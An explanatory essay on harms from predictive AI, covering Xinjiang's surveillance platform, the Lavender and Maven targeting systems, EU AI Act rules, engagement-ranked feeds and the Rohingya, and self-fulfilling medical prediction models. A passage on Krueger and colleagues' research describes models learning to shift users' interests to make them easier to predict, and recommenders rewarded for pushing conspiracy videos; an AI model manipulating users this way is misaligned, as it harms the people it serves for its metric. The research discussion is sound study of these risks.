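According to a leaked official document in the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps, and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. In 2020, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture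 and found that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman's entry recorded four calls from a foreign number, and her sister answered when researchers rang it.

The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational schools that prevented terrorism and says all the students had graduated by the end of 2019. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

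The platform's accuracy depends on what one thinks it was predicting. It must have been very bad at predicting terrorism, because terrorists are so rare that nearly everyone it flagged would have been a false positive. A better predictor of terrorism would have spared most of these people. But the platform seems to have worked as a way of finding people who were religious, had foreign contacts or avoided the state's attention. The woman in Aksu, for example, really had received calls from abroad. Making the platform better at finding such people would have put more of them in camps.

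The region's leaders had decided on mass detention, and they relied on informants, home visits and local officials' lists as well as the platform. Without the platform, they would probably still have filled camps, though perhaps more slowly and with different people.

### Do classifiers make repression cheaper?

Surveillance used to need a great many people. In 1989, East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Such an organisation is expensive, and it is politically risky because its members may leak secrets, take pity on their neighbours or refuse orders. The economic argument about AI is that classifiers replace much of this labour. If a government can investigate only a small share of the population, a model that picks out the people the government cares about makes each investigator far more useful.

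According to another of the China Cables, the platform identified more than 1.8 million people in Xinjiang who had used Zapya, a file-sharing app, and then narrowed the list to about 40,000. Officers were to investigate only these people, about 2% of the original group, one by one.

The best empirical test is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined records of some 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with nearly 3 million government contracts. Local police bought significantly more face recognition software in the quarter after an episode. To test whether the software reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the software than in places that hadn't.

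This is decent but not conclusive evidence that the technology suppresses protest. The economists could not estimate the effect directly, and places that buy face recognition may also police protests more heavily in other ways. Their unrest data come from news reports, which censors might suppress more thoroughly in the same places.

At least in its early years, Xinjiang's surveillance platform seems to have let the state do more with a larger security force rather than replace people with software. The region advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in a single year while it was building the platform, and officers had to type in much of the data by hand. The state may need fewer officers later, once the cameras are up and the databases are full.

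### Lavender

Abraham (2024) reports in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, that the Israeli military used a classifier to choose people to bomb in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, described software that scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people.

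Developers trained Lavender on data about known militants and had it look for similar people in the rest of the population. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes Lavender used a method called positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain confirmed members of the target group but no confirmed non-members. Features that could raise a person's score probably included being in a chat group with a suspect and changing phones often, which many people do in a war. One officer told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to select civilians.

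According to these officers, about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. It may well not have held, because officers said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and a lower threshold normally brings in a larger share of mistakes. The check also used a broad standard for a correct identification, since an affiliation with Hamas can be loose.

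Even a perfect list would have led to many civilian deaths. The officers said the army preferred to bomb targets at home, usually at night with their families there, and often used unguided bombs for junior militants. Two of them said it permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike on a correctly identified militant could therefore kill more civilians than a strike on someone misidentified, depending on who was in the house. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* reports that an internal Israeli intelligence database implied that 83% of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure covers all kinds of attack, so it doesn't measure Lavender's effect, but it suggests that a 90% accurate list would do little to protect bystanders.

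The military rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it does not use an AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify every target. It also denied making blanket judgements about acceptable civilian deaths and said that most of its munitions were precision-guided.

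The denial that any such predictor exists is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture, which both Abraham and Human Rights Watch describe, the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit presented a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists" that the military had used in Gaza in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. The lecture doesn't show how officers used Lavender after October 2023, so that part of the story still depends on the anonymous sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to a concern with speed over accuracy, but that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

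Israel had already decided to treat every Hamas fighter, however junior, as someone it could bomb at home. But it didn't know who most of the junior fighters were, and its earlier procedure for approving human targets was so slow that lists ran to only a few dozen names. If the officers are right, Israel needed something like Lavender to carry out this policy at that scale. That gives the model a larger causal role than the Dutch welfare score had, though without it an army under such pressure for targets might have found a cruder way to choose them. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, but there is no public record of how many resulted from strikes on people Lavender had listed.

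### Target lists in Ukraine and Iran

AI-assisted targeting has since become normal. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine use AI to select targets, and that a Ukrainian minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month.

The American system is Maven, built mainly by Palantir. Image classifiers draw yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite pictures, and an operator can check a boxed target, compare the available weapons and order the strike on the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. On the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026,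 Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. Maven is more than a predictive model, because it also recommends weapons and includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance.

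One of the places hit that day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The site had once been military, but by 2018 satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the American reporting, gives these details and adds that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

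The school in Minab was wrongly classified as a barracks, and better information would have saved the children. The error was already in the database, and the public evidence doesn't show that a model made it. Staff trusted the software to make a check that its maker says it was never meant to make. The Pentagon has not released its review, which also blamed staffing cuts, so how much Maven contributed to the deaths remains uncertain. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

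### Is a person who approves in seconds really deciding?

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each person could approve all 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. One of the officers said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*).

The counterfactual test supports him. If the army had removed the approving officers and kept everything else, it would have bombed almost the same people, along with the women whom the officers took off the list. To make a real decision about a target, an officer needs evidence other than the score, enough time to weigh it and the freedom to refuse. By their own account, these officers had little other evidence and little time. They bear some responsibility for taking part, but they weren't really choosing who died.

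The model wasn't an agent either, since it pursued no goal and took no action. Commanders made the real decisions earlier, when they set the threshold, accepted a 10% error rate, allowed men to be bombed at home and decided how many of their neighbours could die with them. They had time to think and could have chosen otherwise. Putting a human at the end of the process can hide these earlier decisions, because it directs attention to the person with the least control.

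One senior officer defended the arrangement to Abraham, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument has some merit, since tired and grieving people do make terrible decisions, and checking a random sample is a form of human control. But the fairer comparison is with the army's earlier practice, in which several people examined each case and a legal adviser signed off. Checking a sample can also only show how many mistakes to expect, not prevent any particular person from being mistakenly targeted.

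The detective in Kentucky, by contrast, had days to decide, could have phoned the bank, and was apparently required by his department's policy to look further. If he relied on the match alone, he neglected a decision that was his to make. An officer with 20 seconds and no access to the evidence can't do better by being more conscientious.

### What does the EU AI Act prohibit?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates predictive systems more directly than any American law and includes rules on policing and surveillance.

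| Use | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring race, religion or political opinions from faces or other biometric data | Banned, with an exception for some police work | 2 February 2025 |
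| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Crime risk scores that also use other evidence | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Outside the Act | n/a |

High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must test them, document them and keep them under human oversight. Systems that score people for public benefits or credit also count as high-risk.

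The exceptions are wide. Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people and trafficking victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and permission from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start first and request permission within 24 hours. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality, so a police force can avoid it by adding facts linked to a crime. The exemption for defence and national security would fully cover Lavender and Maven, and any surveillance platform that a government ran purely for national security.

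An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including those for law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It also delayed the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment kept the existing bans and added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Both concern generative models. The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes them as bans on systems that create intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.

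The Act also tries to stop people from approving a system's output without properly checking it. People who oversee a high-risk system must be aware that they may trust it too much, and they must be able to overrule it. Before anyone acts on a face match from a high-risk system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. However, the Act sets no minimum time for these checks, and EU or national law can waive the second one in policing, migration and border control where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

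## Can a recommender harm a society by predicting what people will click?

A recommender, the software that picks which posts, videos and groups a social media user sees, turns predictions into a feed automatically, without a person reviewing each one. Each prediction matters very little, since a wrong one usually means only a dull post. If recommenders do serious harm, they do it by changing what millions of people read, write and believe.

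### How does a feed rank posts?

When someone opens the app, the recommender collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and often some from strangers. A predictive model then estimates how likely the person is to react to each post in various ways. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of reaction, such as reposting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The recommender multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. If $p_k$ is the probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, then

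$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Suppose the company gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54 |

Post B ranks first, although less than half as many people would like it as would like post A. Post A might be a picture of a friend's new puppy, and post B an insult to everyone who voted for the other party. With these probabilities, B ranks first only if the weight on replies is above 1.5. The model's predictions may be perfectly accurate and don't change with the weight, so the order depends on a business decision about how much replies should count.

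Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) quotes an internal post from December 2019 in which a Facebook employee warned that a comment saying you hate something could count in its favour. Facebook also predicted what each user would share with others. According to the same employee, experiments had shown that removing the models behind those predictions improved the company's measures of misinformation and hate. These experiments come close to a counterfactual test of a single predictive model, although the leaked passage doesn't say how large the improvement was.

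### What happens when the feed trains on its own results?

The feed changes what users see, and the company then trains the next version of the model on how they reacted. Someone who sees mostly angry posts has few chances to click on anything else. People who write posts also notice which ones do well and write more like them, which changes what is available even to users who choose to see the newest posts first. Ranking is therefore a case of performative prediction. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement made an audience more polarised and led it to read more extreme material.

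In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect auto-induced distributional shift, which occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A click predictor's measured accuracy can improve either because it has learned more about its users or because its users have become easier to predict. Their interests may have narrowed, or the mix of users may have changed. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The shift can also be useful, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the crash it predicted.

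Training doesn't necessarily reward a model for causing such shifts. If developers score a model only on the current click, it gets no credit for making next month's clicks easier to predict. It may still change its users, but only as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause shifts "hidden" in this case, and studied what might reveal it.

In their simplest test, a model had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if the model guessed above 0.5 for one number, the other was certain to be zero in the next round. The model could therefore accept a worse score now for an easier task later. With ordinary training, it kept guessing close to zero. The researchers then trained many copies at once and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favored models that benefited from the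 easier later rounds, and it often produced models that made the trade. In a simulated news service, models selected in this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and further. The researchers had designed the simulation so that interests could change, so the result shows that the training method matters but not how much real feeds change people.

Social media companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed on different users and keep the one that holds people's attention longest. A company could end up with a feed that changes its users in profitable ways, even if it trained every model only to predict the next click and nobody intended the change.

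### When does a recommender stop being purely predictive?

A model remains purely predictive if developers train it to estimate reactions and correct it only for being wrong. They might instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards software for the results of its choices. For example, they could train a recommender to pick whatever sequence of posts keeps a user on the app longest over six months. The recommender would then be choosing what to show, and its training would reward it for changing the user in ways that increase viewing. If a month of conspiracy videos would make someone watch twice as much afterwards, training would favour showing them, even if the person clicked on less in the first week. Such a recommender is an agentic system because it chooses actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal, even though it can only show people things.

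A model might estimate the chance that a user will return next week after seeing a given post. Software that sorts posts by this estimate selects them for their effect on the user. A company does the same when it chooses between versions of a feed by how much time people spend on each. In both cases, the goal belongs to the company and the system it has built, while the model only estimates probabilities.

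### Facebook and the Rohingya

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000, over 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State, into Bangladesh. For years before the campaign and throughout it, Facebook in Myanmar was full of posts describing the Rohingya as invaders or animals and calling for their deaths.

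In its 2018 report, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant" and noted that for most users in the country, Facebook was the internet. It described the company's response to hate speech as slow and ineffective, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The mission did not say how much of the violence Facebook had caused, but asked for an independent investigation of that question. A few months earlier, the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further and spoken of a "determining role", according to Time. But the mission named the army as the main perpetrator and recommended investigating its commanders for genocide.

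Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, later told Amnesty International that the mission also had no information about how Facebook's ranking worked. Amnesty tried to fill this gap with interviews with activists and aid workers and documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. It concluded that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" incitement and that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had substantially contributed to the atrocities.

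Some of Amnesty's evidence comes from Myanmar before the campaign. In 2014, Facebook released a set of "flower speech" stickers that users could attach to hateful posts in protest. Activists noticed that the stickers seemed to make the posts more popular, because the ranking counted each one as a sign that people enjoyed the post. One would expect this effect from the scoring formula, though the activists could only observe it from outside. An aid worker who lived in Myanmar until 2018 recalled that the angriest material got the most reactions and that nobody promoting calm appeared in the feed.

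An internal Facebook presentation from 2016 provides less direct evidence. According to the presentation, which was reported along with research on German political groups, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendations. The people who joined weren't in Myanmar, and some of them might have found the groups anyway.

Meta has accepted part of the criticism. When it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, Facebook (2018) admitted that it had not been doing enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) emphasised a minority of users who were trying to incite violence, in a country with little rule of law and little experience of the internet. Human rights experts criticised the assessment for leaving out the effects of ranking. When Amnesty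 asked what Meta had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from spreading hatred, the company replied that it could not discuss that period because of lawsuits.

### Can ranking be separated from hosting?

Facebook could have caused much of the harm it did in Myanmar without predicting what people would click, just by storing hateful posts and showing them to people who looked for them. In mid-2014, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the whole country. The army also paid Facebook to promote the page of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, so some of his reach came from advertising. His followers would have seen his posts even in a chronological feed. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines the army's part in spreading hateful material through 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017.

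American courts have so far declined to treat ranking as separate from publishing. Rohingya plaintiffs sued Meta over its algorithms, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that Judge Ryan Nelson reasoned that the plaintiffs were complaining that Facebook promoted posts because people engaged with them, which counts as publishing. Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, therefore covers it. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), who are lawyers, call this standard doctrine based on binding precedent.

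The judges were unhappy with the precedent. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Goldman (2026) complains that they didn't need to discuss that law, because the lower court had dismissed the suit as filed too late. In June, Meta was opposing a request for the full court to rehear the case, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026).

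A recommender can have its own effects even if it is legally inseparable from the rest of a platform, and Meta can measure those effects. In 2020, its staff investigated a video by U Wirathu, a nationalist monk whom it had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the views had come from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a recommended video after the previous one ends. Most of those views would probably not have happened without the recommender. Chaining accounted for 53% of viewing time for all video in Myanmar. Views and viewing time are slightly different measures, but Wirathu's video seems to have depended on recommendations at least as much as ordinary videos did.

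However, the Wirathu video dates from three years after the massacres, and Meta has not published comparable figures for 2017. Ranking probably spread anti-Rohingya posts much further than hosting alone would have, because they attracted the reactions that Facebook rewarded. But nobody outside the company can say how much further, or how many of the extra readers then acted differently.

### What have experiments with feeds found?

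Experiments provide much better evidence about ranking, though the main ones took place in the United States. Researchers usually report the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and an effect of 0.12 would move them to about the 55th.

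In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all of them. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 standard deviations). Reading them also made people feel worse about the other side (0.17 standard deviations). The users' choices of whom to follow can't explain the difference, because the comparison tweets all came from accounts they had chosen. But the users rated each tweet immediately after reading it, and the feeling may not have lasted.

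The largest studies of lasting effects, published in 2023, came from academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues sampled more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram and randomly assigned some of them to a chronological feed for three months. This group used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes and dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people fewer sources they agreed with also found no effect on polarisation.

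Researchers have since disputed whether those results clear the algorithm of harm. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that the study had not compared chronological order with the usual algorithm, because Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation. A second objection is that when one person's feed is switched, their friends still use the ranked feed and authors still write for it. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta study could not detect effects that reach a person through these friends and authors.

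A third explanation comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the roughly 3,800 who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no measurable effect.

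The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If ranking had similarly shaped whom Facebook's users followed, switching off the algorithm in 2020 came too late to reveal its influence. People who pick a chronological feed may also differ from people who don't, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. The study shows that ranking can change opinions, but neither switch affected partisanship or dislike of the other party.

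Some researchers have instead changed what the ranking rewards. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and the researchers moved posts with at least four of them. The ten-day experiment included 1,256 people in the summer of 2024, and the researchers changed the feeds for the last seven days.

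On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, since the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 4 degrees. Changing how many of these posts people saw had no detectable effect on how much they used X, so a platform might be able to show fewer of them without losing much usage.

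*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some, for example, moved up posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. They had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit.

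Six months of altered feeds did not have a clearly larger effect than one week did in the earlier experiment. This suggests that the benefit doesn't simply build up over time, although the two teams made different changes. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt and the change would also reach phones, which the extension couldn't. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

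### How can small effects and serious harm both be true?

These experiments measured average effects in the United States, which are a poor guide to the worst case elsewhere, so they don't show that ranking had little effect in Myanmar.

One reason is that a small minority is enough to cause violence. Suppose willingness to join a mob follows a bell curve, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average would join. In a population of 10 million, that is about 13,500 people. If a feed moves everyone up by 0.1 standard deviations, the number rises to about 18,700, an increase of 38%. These numbers are only illustrative. The American experiment that measured support for partisan violence found no change, and a real feed would move some people a great deal and others not at all.

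Averages also hide single events. In July 2014, a Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist woman in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city. The post spread widely and set off deadly riots, and the authorities blocked Facebook to stop the violence. A survey of Facebook users across the country might have found no change in average attitudes that month.

The consequences of a change in attitudes also depend on the setting. An American who sees an inflammatory post can usually check it against other news, and police will probably intervene if a crowd gathers. In Myanmar, most users had no other source online, the authorities repeated the rumours in milder language, and the army was willing to burn villages. Public support for such an army is more dangerous than an American's slightly lower opinion of the other party.

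None of this is evidence that the effect in Myanmar was large. It only means that the American results can't rule it out.

### Do users and authors explain most of the harm?

Defenders of recommenders argue that people wrote the hateful posts, other people chose to read them, and the model merely learned what they wanted. Research on YouTube supports the claim that people chose this content. Studies that Milli and colleagues review found that people often reached extremist channels through subscriptions or links from other websites. Many people had previously believed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers to those channels step by step.

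Milli and colleagues tested the claim that ranking serves people's wishes by asking users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The feed therefore kept people reading while showing them political tweets they said they wanted less.

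The researchers also made a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it left out tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. It still contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as the ranked feed did. People apparently want to read some abuse of the other party, and a recommender that followed their stated wishes would keep supplying it. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have included more friendly posts from the other side.

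User choice explains part of the hostility in a feed, but ranking affects those choices. The ranked feed on X, for example, changed whom people followed. Researchers need to know how a subscriber first came across an account before they can count the subscription as a free choice.

The argument about authors is stronger in Myanmar. The state had been stigmatising the Rohingya since the 1960s, and the army planned and carried out the killings. There would have been no campaign on that scale without the army, which would still have had its soldiers, its propaganda and a public that had heard hostile claims about the Rohingya for decades if Facebook had not ranked posts by engagement. On this evidence, Facebook's model was much less important to the killing than the Israeli target list was to the bombing of junior militants in their homes, because the soldiers didn't need a prediction to find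 Rohingya villages.

Facebook's ranking, though, attracted some of the people who published false stories in Myanmar. In 2016, Facebook introduced Instant Articles there, a programme that paid publishers for views and clicks. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked in the country, found that legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in 2015, two by 2017 and none by 2018. Sites producing clickbait and false news replaced them, and many spread stories about Rohingya birth rates or weapons hidden in mosques. Rio told Amnesty International that some of the owners had no political motive and published whatever got clicks, and that a few even supported the party of Aung San Suu Kyi, then the army's civilian rival.

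These publishers would probably have written something else if Facebook had paid and ranked them differently. Their stories can't have caused the army's decision to attack, but Rio believes they helped to build public support for it. Meta could make it much clearer how much the ranking added by publishing how many views of the most widely read anti-Rohingya posts of 2017 came from followers, friends who shared them, paid promotion and its own recommendations.

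## Can an accurate prediction cause harm because people act on it?

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how a prediction can help bring about the outcome it predicts. If the borrower defaults, the bank has no obvious reason to doubt its model. Social media feeds also change the clicks they predict, but the consequences can be more serious in a hospital, where doctors may withhold treatment when a model predicts a poor outcome.

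### Can a model harm patients and still look accurate?

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts who will live for another six months, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best prospects. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients radiotherapy helps and treats only the others.

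Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients in each of two groups, and 80 survive in group A and 40 in group B. A model trained on these records predicts an 80% chance of survival for everyone in group A and a 40% chance for everyone in group B. Based on these predictions, the hospital stops treating group B, and only 10 of the next 100 patients in that group survive.

| | Before the model | With the model |
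|---|---:|---:|
| Group A: survive / die | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| Group B: survive / die | 40 / 60 | 10 / 90 |
| Total: survive / die | 120 / 80 | 90 / 110 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The AUC is the usual measure of discrimination, here the chance that a random survivor scores higher than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC depends on the share of survivors who are in the higher-scoring group, $a_s$, and the share of non-survivors who are in it, $a_d$:

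$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + a_s - a_d).$$

Before the change, $a_s$ is 80/120 and $a_d$ is 20/80, which gives 0.71. After the change, thirty more people have died, but the model appears to have improved because $a_s$ is now 80/90 and $a_d$ is 20/110, which gives 0.85.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model with a given cut-off self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy. They prove that a model can be both in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and the model leads them to treat only one group. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with good prospects, the AUC can't fall. This holds however well or badly the model ranked patients in the old records,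 so testing it on past patients, even at other hospitals, can't rule out the harm.

The researchers' simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so their work shows that this harm is possible but not how common it is. Doctors use some scores in the way the theorem describes. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with poor prospects a futile treatment, though the paper doesn't show that using it has led to any deaths.

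Doctors can make the same mistake without a model. If they believe that group B is beyond help, they will treat fewer of its members and more will die. But doctors disagree, and when a more hopeful colleague treats some of these patients, their outcomes provide evidence that the treatment works. A model with a fixed cut-off can prevent those exceptions across a whole hospital, so that evidence is never collected.

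### What does a change in accuracy mean?

A calibration check would have hinted at the problem in the invented hospital, because the model predicted 40% survival for group B and only 10% survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment. If the model was calibrated before deployment, its prediction for each group matched that group's survival under the old policy. If it is still calibrated afterward, the same prediction also matches survival under the new policy, so survival hasn't changed in either group. For each group, doctors must have either kept the same treatment or changed it without affecting survival.

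"No use" is slightly too strong, because withdrawing a treatment that doesn't prolong life can still spare patients its side effects, which is what the cancer centre wanted. Patients may also want to know their chances even if knowing doesn't change their care.

A fall in AUC can be good news, just as a rise can be bad. In the theorem's setting only one group's treatment changes, so a higher AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved apart, and a lower one means that they have moved closer together. Whether this is good depends on which group changed:

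| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this comparison only for judging, after the fact, models that hospitals introduced without proper testing.

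### Why can a successful warning look wrong?

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and in many patients the drop never happens. Anyone who then compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

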